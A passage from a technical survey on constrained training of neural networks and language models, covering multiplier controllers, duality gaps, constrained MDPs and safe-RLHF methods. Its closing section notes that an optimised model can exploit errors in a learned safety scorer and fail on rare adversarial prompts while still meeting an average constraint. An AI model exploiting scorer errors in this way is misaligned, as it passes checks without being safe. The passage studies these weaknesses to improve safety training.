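Suppose a violation has fallen from 0.10 to 0.06, κᵢ is 1, and there is no smoothing. Gradient ascent adds 0.06 to the multiplier. A controller with κₚ = 1 adds only 0.02, and one with κₚ = 2 subtracts 0.02, lowering the multiplier while the constraint is still violated. Sohrabi and colleagues prove that ordinary momentum is the same rule with a negative κₚ, which is −90 times the step size for a momentum of 0.9.

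The controller was tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with the constraint that at most 30% of each selected layer could remain in use. All the methods used the same step size.

| Multiplier update | Test accuracy | Layers compared with the 30% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 84.1% | 5.2 to 27.8 points below |
| Momentum of 0.3 | 82.5% | 2.3 to 26.3 points below |
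| Gradient ascent with resets | 85.3% | On the limit to 1.2 points above |
| PI controller, κₚ = 8 | 86.2% | 1.7 points below to 0.1 above |

Gradient ascent pruned some layers almost completely. The controller used nearly all of the permitted capacity and had the highest accuracy. Raising κₚ steadily reduced the overshoot until the model narrowly failed to meet the limit, so a user can tune κₚ by bisection.

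On the task with ten groups, the controller's advantage was smaller and depended on smoothing. Both methods cut the largest gap from 20% to about 1.7%. With a smoothing coefficient of 0.99, the controller reached a training accuracy of 92.4%, compared with 89% for gradient ascent. Without smoothing, it amplified the noise in the violations and became unstable. Gradient ascent already worked well here, so it makes sense to add damping only after the plots show overshoot or oscillation.

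Wiedemann and colleagues also tried the augmented Lagrangian, which adds damping, on their monotone network, whose output must never decrease. It left no violations in 73 of 100 runs, compared with 2 each for the ordinary Lagrangian and a penalty on violations. On average, the ordinary Lagrangian broke the constraint at 2.0% of the test points, the penalty at 0.6% and the augmented Lagrangian at 0.5%.

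Results on images are harder to interpret. In *FairALM*, Lokhande, Akash and colleagues (2020) trained networks to tell apart pairs of activities, such as cooking and driving, with similar error rates for men and women. Their version of the augmented Lagrangian left no gap between men and women on any of the four pairs. The ordinary Lagrangian left gaps of 3.5, 12.0, 0 and 5.8 points, and the proxy-Lagrangian had the same gaps on three pairs but a gap of 26.0 points on the fourth. FairALM's error was higher than the ordinary Lagrangian's on three of the pairs (20.0% against 12.4% for shaving and moisturising, for example). The datasets were small, and on the first pair the unconstrained network had an error of 17.9%, against 3.6% for FairALM, so differences in training may matter as much here as the choice of method.

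Lokhande and colleagues also prove a convergence rate of 1/T, up to logarithmic factors, for a learner that chooses among a list of classifiers. The theorem applies to the game with a quadratic penalty for moving the multiplier, and the rate requires the weight of that penalty to grow with T. The theorem does not show that the saddle-point gap of the original game shrinks as fast.

### Constraints against tuned penalties

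Ramirez and colleagues' objection that lowering the coefficient can look like routine tuning matters most for safety. If a language model must produce no unsafe responses, a lower coefficient may make its answers more helpful but allow a few unsafe ones, and there is no record of this trade-off in the training objective.

Cotter and colleagues add a practical reason, from their work at Google, to use constraints instead of penalties. A requirement of 80% recall in India means the same thing however many other constraints there are, whereas a penalty coefficient for that recall has to change whenever someone adds another penalty.

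The main argument for penalties is that they are simpler. They give a single loss to minimise, work with familiar optimisers and schedules, and add no second player that can oscillate. With moderate tuning, they often produce an acceptable model. Ramirez and colleagues accept all of this, and also that damping adds settings of its own. They answer that a poor penalty coefficient changes the problem being solved, while a poor multiplier step size only worsens the solution to the intended problem.

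That answer is convincing when the limit is firm and the trade-off between loss and violation is steep or irregular, as in the 70% task. It is weaker when one penalty has a smooth effect and the team has time for several runs. On the monotone network, the plain Lagrangian did worse than the simpler penalty, so switching methods without checking the result is risky.

Ramirez and colleagues recommend first trying to build the requirement into the model, for example with an output layer that cannot produce a forbidden value. For small problems where this isn't possible, they suggest sequential quadratic programming, which solves a series of simpler approximations and usually needs far fewer steps. They recommend multiplier methods for large networks where neither option is practical.

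### When the duality gap is small

The duality gap measures how much is lost by training one network instead of a mixture. In the cosine example, it is 0.37, the difference between the best single point and the best mixture. A damped method finds the best single point but cannot match the best mixture.

Luiz Chamon, Alejandro Ribeiro and their co-authors have shown that the gap is small for rich families of models. The reason is that a third network can often imitate the average of two networks' outputs. If the loss is convex in the output, this third network does at least as well as choosing between the two at random, apart from the error of imitation. Boero and colleagues prove a version for limits that must hold at every data point:

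duality gap ≤ M(δ₀ + δΛ).

M bounds how fast the losses change with the network's output. For any average of networks, there must be a single network that matches it to within δ at every point where the constraints apply and, for the main loss, to within δ₀ on average over the data. Λ is the average optimal multiplier after tightening the constraints by Mδ. If M = 1, δ = δ₀ = 0.01 and Λ = 4, the gap is at most 0.05.

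The result has three conditions:

- The losses are convex in the network's output, strongly so for the main loss, and have no jumps.
- The family of networks can closely imitate averages of its members, which sufficiently wide networks can do.
- The tightened problem has optimal multipliers, for which strict feasibility is enough in a more general version of the theory.

Squared error meets the first condition even though it is not convex in the network's parameters. An approval rate fails it because the rate jumps when a score crosses zero. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a small gap for the bank's actual limit on approval rates, however large the network, but it can apply to a smooth convex substitute for that limit.

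A small gap also does not guarantee that training will find the right network. At the optimal multipliers, several networks can have the same lowest Lagrangian, and some may break the limits. Boero and colleagues prove only that at least one of them nearly meets the limits and has close to the best loss. Their bound on the loss includes the average of each multiplier times the slack in its constraint, which the user can compute after training. For the invented bank, this quantity equals the 3.3 points of extra error from using model b alone. For limits on averages, Boero and colleagues report that earlier work by Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro covers every network with the lowest Lagrangian.

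### When a regularised leader gets stuck

Some no-regret algorithms can fail when used to optimise a single non-convex function. Follow-the-regularised-leader chooses the point that does best against the sum of all past gradients, minus a penalty for size. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) proved in *Follow the Regularized Leader Does Not Converge in Constrained Optimization* that it may never approach a stationary point, where no small allowed move improves the objective to first order. The objective never gets worse as the algorithm runs, but a clear direction of improvement is always available. A large step size is not the cause, because the proof treats time as continuous.

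In the construction, two coordinates trace a wave that oscillates ever more slowly as it approaches an edge. Another 1,024 coordinates start at zero and cannot go below it. Raising one of them would improve the objective while the wave is inside that coordinate's narrow band, and worsen it otherwise. The wave is always inside at least one band, but it spends so little time in each that every coordinate's total gradient stays negative, so the algorithm leaves them all at zero. Projected gradient steps use only the current gradient, so they would raise a coordinate immediately.

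The theorem does not undermine the guarantees for multipliers, which concern average play, because the payoff is linear in the multipliers and follow-the-regularised-leader still has low regret. The result matters more for the learner, but only where bounds on the parameters take effect, because away from them the algorithm moves exactly as gradient steps do. The counterexample needs an unusual objective that is smooth but not analytic (an analytic function equals its own power series near every point). For analytic objectives on a region with flat sides, Anagnostides and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a stationary point. Their proof of failure uses a Euclidean penalty on size and does not cover exponentiated gradient.

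The same kind of backlog can delay a multiplier if the program keeps an unclipped total of the violations. Suppose the step size is 1 and a model stays 5 percentage points inside a limit for 1,000 steps. The total falls to −50. If the model then exceeds the limit by 10 percentage points, the multiplier stays at zero for another 500 steps. Projected gradient ascent avoids this delay by clipping the multiplier after every step, so the multiplier responds on the next step. A PI controller can avoid it too, by applying each change to the clipped multiplier instead of storing an unclipped total.

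## Training policies and language models under constraints

A classifier labels each record separately, but a policy chooses a series of actions, and each action affects the situations that follow. Limits on a policy therefore apply to totals or averages over time. A wireless network controller, for example, may have to maximise throughput while keeping average connectivity above a target rate. The game still works when the learner trains by reinforcement learning. The hard part is producing a single policy or language model that meets the limits, without having to pick at random among all the versions trained along the way.

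### Constrained decision processes

A constrained Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, and probabilities of reaching each next state given the current state and action. The policy π gives each action a probability in each state. Every step yields a reward r and m further scores c₁, …, cₘ, and a discount factor γ below 1 gives later steps less weight. Write V(π) for the expected discounted total of the reward and Vₖ(π) for that of score k. The problem is to

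maximise V(π) subject to Vₖ(π) ≥ bₖ for k = 1, …, m.

The learner now maximises, so the multiplier player minimises, and the Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = V(π) + Σₖ λₖ(Vₖ(π) − bₖ).

Because expectation is linear, the Lagrangian for fixed multipliers is the expected total of a single combined reward, r + Σₖ λₖcₖ, minus a constant. The learner can therefore find its best response by solving an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with that reward. For example, if a robot earns one point per delivery and one safety point per step without a collision, λ = 0.5 means training it on its delivery points plus half its safety points.

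### Why the best policy may be random

*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a small example with one state and two actions. Action 1 has a reward of 1 and a safety score of 0, while action 2 has a reward of 0 and a safety score of 1. The expected safety score must be at least 0.7. Always choosing action 1 violates this constraint, and always choosing action 2 satisfies it but earns no reward. The best policy chooses action 1 with probability 0.3.

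As with the invented bank's two models, finding the right multiplier does not guarantee a policy that stays within the limit. The combined rewards are 1 and λ, so when λ has its correct value of 1, every policy is a best response, including those that break the limit.

A mixture of the policies from all rounds would work, but it takes a lot of memory, and the policy drawn for a run may break the limit badly. Averaging the policies' action probabilities in each state does not solve this when there are several states. If one policy passes an obstacle on the left and another on the right, a policy that averages the two at every step may run into it.

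### Smoothing the best response with entropy

Lu and colleagues avoid mixtures by adding a bonus for randomness. In each state the policy visits, it earns τ times the entropy of its action probabilities. Every combined reward then has exactly one best policy. In the example, that policy chooses action 1 with probability

1/(1 + exp((λ − 1)/τ)).

With τ = 0.1, the probability is 30% at λ = 1.085, and raising λ by another 0.01 lowers the probability by 2 percentage points. Without the bonus, the probability would drop from 100% to zero as λ passes 1. The bonus therefore makes the dual function, which is the learner's best payoff at each λ, smooth. Its slope in λₖ is Vₖ − bₖ at the best policy, so the program can minimise it by gradient descent.

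A large bonus lowers the reward by an amount of order τ, but a small one makes the best response change abruptly as λ changes. With τ = 0.01, the same increase in λ lowers the probability by 16 percentage points. Reaching an accuracy of ε requires τ of order ε.

Each round of the algorithm has two parts:

1. Take K policy steps on the combined reward, starting from the last round's policy.
2. Measure every Vₖ and move λₖ against the slope, with an extra pull towards zero from a quadratic term (μ/2)‖λ‖².

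After the last round, the program solves the reinforcement learning problem once more at the final multipliers and returns the single resulting policy. A policy step makes the probability of action a in state s proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ), where Q(s, a) is the expected total, including entropy bonuses, from taking a and then following the current policy.

The table gives the number of policy steps needed for accuracy ε. It leaves out constants and logarithms.

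| Variant | Policy steps in total | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Near-exact best response each round, no quadratic term | 1/ε⁴ | 100 million |
| Near-exact best response each round, with quadratic term | 1/ε² | 10,000 |
| One policy step per round | 1/ε⁵ | 10 billion |
| One policy step per round after a good start | 1/ε^3.5 | 10 million |
| Two policy steps per round after a good start | 1/ε^2.75 | 320,000 |

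One step can be enough because λ moves only a little each round, so the best policy does too. Near the best policy, each step also roughly squares the error. For γ = 0.9, an error of 0.01 in the log-probabilities becomes at most 9 × 0.01² = 0.0009 after one step. For an error of 0.2, the bound is 0.36, which is larger than the original error, so the bound guarantees progress only if the policy starts close enough. Starting close enough requires solving the first round's problem accurately, which takes on the order of log(1/ε) steps.

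In this theory, the version with near-exact best responses needs the fewest total steps, so skipping the inner loop saves no computation. The advantage of single steps is a simpler program with no inner loop to tune.

### How the rates compare with earlier work

Many earlier proofs assume coverage, meaning that every state has some chance of being the starting state. A robot that always starts at its charging station violates this assumption. Lu and colleagues don't need it, and they list only two earlier methods that also avoid it while handling multiple constraints with exact tabular policies. The method by Müller and colleagues needs on the order of 1/ε¹⁰ steps and applies only to problems of fixed length, while the one by Moskovitz and colleagues has no stated rate.

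Assuming coverage, Ying and colleagues had already reached a rate of 1/ε² in 2022 by using Nesterov acceleration on the dual. Some methods achieve log(1/ε), but each has a restriction, such as handling only one constraint or reaching that rate only when ε is very small.

The new rates assume that the program computes Q exactly for a finite list of states and actions. For policies built from a fixed set of features, the 1/ε^3.5 rate still holds if the features can represent Q to within order ε⁴. For ε = 0.01, that is an error of about 10⁻⁸, which few practical features would achieve. The theory doesn't cover neural networks.

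The experiments are small. On the two-action problem, an older method that takes one step for each player keeps oscillating over 1,000 rounds, while the new one settles. This shows the benefit of the entropy bonus. It doesn't test whether one step per round is enough, because with a single state and no future rewards, Q equals the combined reward and one step gives the exact best response.

The other two tests are grid problems. In one, with 21 states, the agent has to reach a goal without falling into a chasm. In the other, with 25 states, it looks for treasure among landmines. The safety total in the landmine test must be at least 9.99 out of a possible 10, which limits the expected discounted number of mine hits to 0.01. Lu and colleagues tuned their method and five earlier ones by grid search, and theirs converged fastest, without oscillating. But coverage holds in both tests because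 the starting state is drawn uniformly, so the results do not show how the methods compare when coverage fails.

### Language models

A language model is a policy whose state is the prompt x and whose action is a whole response y. Training it on human preferences usually begins with a reward model. People compare pairs of responses, and the reward model learns to score responses so that the probability of preferring one to the other is a logistic function of the difference in their scores. The language model then learns to produce responses with high scores.

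Constrained training uses two such models, one for helpfulness, r(x, y), and one for safety, g(x, y), where a higher g means less harm. The program starts from a reference model π_ref, and the trained model's average safety score must exceed the reference's by at least b. Write h(x, y) for g(x, y) minus the reference's average score and minus b. The problem is to

maximise E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) subject to E[h] ≥ 0.

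The Kullback–Leibler term, whose strength is set by β, penalises drifting from the reference model. Like the entropy bonus, it also makes the best response unique.

To derive the best response, fix λ and a prompt, and write S(y) = r + λh. The learner's payoff is

Σ π(y)S(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

Since S(y) = β log exp(S(y)/β), the two sums combine into

−β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(S(y)/β)) ).

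Let Z be the sum of π_ref(y) exp(S(y)/β) over all responses, and define

π_λ(y) = π_ref(y) exp(S(y)/β)/Z.

The payoff then equals β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π_λ). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when π = π_λ. The best response is therefore π_λ, which is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(S/β) and rescaled. The dual function is β times the average of log Z over prompts.

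*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) uses a version of the two-action problem. A helpful but risky response has a reward of 1 and may appear at most 30% of the time, which is also how often the reference model gives it. With β = 0.05, the best-response policy gives it with odds of (3/7) × exp((1 − λ)/0.05). Its probability is 54% at λ = 0.95, exactly 30% at λ = 1, and 14% at λ = 1.05.

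The formula does not directly give the weights of a network, and nobody can sum over all possible responses to compute Z. Four methods address these problems in different ways.

| Method | What the program does | Theory for the final model |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating steps | A few training steps, then a multiplier step | No convergence guarantee |
| Multipliers first | Computes λ from the reference model's responses, then trains once | Error limited by what the network can represent |
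| Repeated solves | Retrains at each new λ | Error limited by what the network can represent |
| Optimistic updates | Alternating steps with predicted gradients | Geometric convergence to near the optimum |

### Alternating steps

Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues published in 2024, updates the language model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and adjusts the multiplier during training. It fits easily into existing training software. But Li and colleagues point out that its final model has no convergence guarantee, even in the idealised case where training can choose any distribution over responses.

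### Solving for the multipliers first

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, remove the second player from training. They draw responses from the reference model, score them, and use the scores to estimate log Z for any λ. They then minimise the estimated dual function over λ ≥ 0, which is a convex problem with one variable per constraint. Gradient descent converges geometrically near the solution. Finally, they train the language model once, on r + λg. For Li and colleagues' two responses, this method finds λ = 1 without any training.

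The same scored responses can be reused for many values of b. Huang and colleagues used 1,000 prompts with 128 responses each. About 600 prompts were enough for a stable estimate at reasonably large margins, but with fewer than 100 responses per prompt, the estimate of λ was too high, particularly for strict limits. A likely reason is that small samples miss the rare, very safe responses that the trained model could produce more often.

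For the training step, they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses without a reinforcement learning loop, and used the combined reward to decide which response in each pair counted as better. In their 2024 experiments on a 7-billion-parameter model, they tried eight margins between −1.4 and 5.4, and the safety gains after training were close to the predicted ones. With GPT-4 as the judge, their models were safer at each level of helpfulness than Safe RLHF's released model and models trained by DPO on a single goal. A second version of the method, which needs no separate reward or safety model, did slightly worse.

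### Repeated solves

The multiplier λ computed in advance is correct for the ideal best response, but a trained network only approximates that response. *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures the trained model's safety, corrects λ, and trains again.

The error bound depends on ν, which measures how closely the network can match any given policy, with smaller values meaning a closer match. If training finds the best weights for each λ, the final model's reward and safety are within order √ν of the best constrained policy's, so making ν 100 times smaller makes the bound 10 times smaller. Computing λ in advance has the same proven rate with smaller constants, so the theory gives no reason to prefer repeated solves.

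The experiments favour repeated solves over training once. Zhang and colleagues gave both methods the same number of passes through the data and started the repeated solves from the λ that the train-once method had computed. After each pass, they updated λ using 64 responses to each of 600 prompts. For required safety gains from 3 to 9 points, repeated solves stayed closer to the target, while training once fell short of the smaller targets and overshot the larger ones. Models trained with repeated solves also gave more helpful responses at the same level of safety.

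A second experiment required gains in both harmlessness and humour. The 14 trained models generally met both limits, and their gains in helpfulness depended mainly on the harmlessness limit:

| Required harmlessness gain | Required humour gain | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.45 | +0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.55 | +0.27 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | +0.99 |
| 0.30 | 1.20 | +0.84 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.02 |

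Raising the humour limit by 0.90 lowered helpfulness by 0.15 points, while raising the harmlessness limit by 0.85 lowered it by about 0.63. All these models had about 7 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues say larger models need further tests.

### Optimistic updates

Li and colleagues keep the alternating steps, which take little compute, but add a prediction of the next gradient. If training can choose any distribution over responses, the final policy and multipliers converge geometrically to the saddle point. If the policy is a neural network, they converge to a neighbourhood of it, whose size depends on errors in the training steps and on the smallest probability that the model gives any response. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, so the smallest probability is at most about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰, and the bound may be too loose to be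 useful.

On the problem with two responses, optimistic updates converge, while standard ones keep oscillating with a step size of 0.6 for both players. The result depends on the order of the updates. Near the solution, the distance to it grows by about 2% per round if both players respond to the previous round's choices, but shrinks by about 1.5% if the multiplier player responds to the policy's latest step. The example is therefore weaker evidence against Safe RLHF, which updates the policy and the multiplier in turn.

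In the test on a 7-billion-parameter model, Li and colleagues trained the policy with PPO and made the multiplier update optimistic by replacing the latest gradient gₜ with 2gₜ − gₜ₋₁. They chose step sizes large enough to make the ordinary method unstable. The optimistic version met the safety limit and scored higher than the ordinary method on both helpfulness and safety. The test shows that the optimistic version tolerates poorly chosen step sizes better, but not that it beats a well-tuned ordinary method.

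A team that already has scored responses from its reference model can start by computing λ in advance, since this takes only one training run. If the trained model misses its safety target, the team can adjust λ and retrain. Alternating or optimistic steps make more sense when training already uses PPO and the team can monitor λ for oscillation.

### What a safety constraint guarantees

Even when any of these methods works perfectly, it only makes the average safety score over the training prompts meet the limit, so individual answers can still be dangerous. A model that scores 10 on 95% of its answers and −30 on the other 5% averages 8. A model that scores 8 on every answer has the same average, so both satisfy the constraint equally well. Constrained decision processes have the same weakness, because the expected total can meet its limit even if some runs are disastrous.

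The average also depends on the mix of prompts. If 1% of training prompts are attempts to get dangerous instructions, the model can fail on all of them with little effect on the average. After deployment, some users may send only such prompts.

The scores come from a learned model. Huang and colleagues prove that the true safety gain falls short of b by at most an amount proportional to the safety model's error. However, they measure this error on the reference model's responses, and training moves the policy away from those towards responses that score well. With β = 0.1 and λ = 0.75, two values from their experiments, if the safety model overrates a response by one point, the best-response policy makes it exp(7.5), or about 1,800, times as likely relative to the others.

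Comparisons between responses to the same prompt also don't determine the zero point of the score, because adding the same amount to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences. A fixed threshold on the average score can therefore be arbitrary. This is one reason why Huang and colleagues instead set the threshold on the gain over the reference model, where any such shift cancels. But a model that improves on an unsafe reference model may still be unsafe.

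Zhang and colleagues measured their gains, and Li and colleagues their test scores, with the same reward and safety models that guided training. These results show that the optimisation worked, but they cannot reveal harms that the safety model misses. An audit therefore needs new prompts and different evaluators, preferably people.

### Stricter constraints

One remedy is to constrain the share of unsafe answers instead of the average score. The new constraint replaces g with a function that is 1 if an answer's score is above a chosen threshold and 0 otherwise, and requires the function's average to be at least 0.99. This is still a constraint on an average, so the closed form and all four methods apply. It would reject the model that scores −30 on 5% of its answers, as long as the threshold is above −30.

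Choosing the threshold also takes care. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) tested a harmlessness threshold by sorting responses into six bins by score, between −36 and 0, and asking GPT-4 to judge them. GPT-4 judged over 90% of responses scoring −12 or more to be harmless. With a cutoff of −12, nearly one in ten accepted responses could still be harmful.

Limiting the share of failures does not take into account how bad they are. A stricter measure, conditional value at risk, is the average harm in the worst fraction α of answers. If C is an answer's harm, this measure equals

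the minimum over z of z + E[max(0, C − z)]/α.

For a fixed z, the expression is again an average, so the same training methods can limit it. If it meets the limit for at least one z, the conditional value at risk does too, so the program can try several values. With α = 0.05, the measure depends only on the answers scoring −30 in the earlier example. But only a small part of each sample affects the estimate, so training needs many more responses per update.

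*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* applies the constraint when the model answers, rather than during training. At each token, its method, SITAlign, samples possible continuations of the response after each of a few candidate tokens. It then computes multipliers for that position and favours tokens whose expected final scores meet the thresholds. Good answers to other prompts therefore can't offset a bad answer to this one. On a safety dataset, with a threshold on harmlessness, SITAlign's helpfulness win-or-tie rate, as judged by GPT-4, was 22.3% better than that of the leading method for decoding with several goals. The constraint still covers an expectation over possible continuations, and the sampling takes a lot of compute. With 10 candidate tokens and two reward models, a 100-token answer requires at least 2,000 sampled continuations.

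*Every Sample Counts* constrains individual training examples during fine-tuning, so good results on easy examples cannot offset a failure on a hard one. However, these constraints apply directly only to examples in the training set.

A model trained under any of these constraints still has to be tested. If a judge finds no harmful answers among 3,000 independent test prompts, the team can be 95% confident that the rate of harmful answers is below about 0.1%, for prompts of that kind and by that judge's standard. At a rate of 0.1%, a system that gives a million answers a day would give 1,000 harmful ones.
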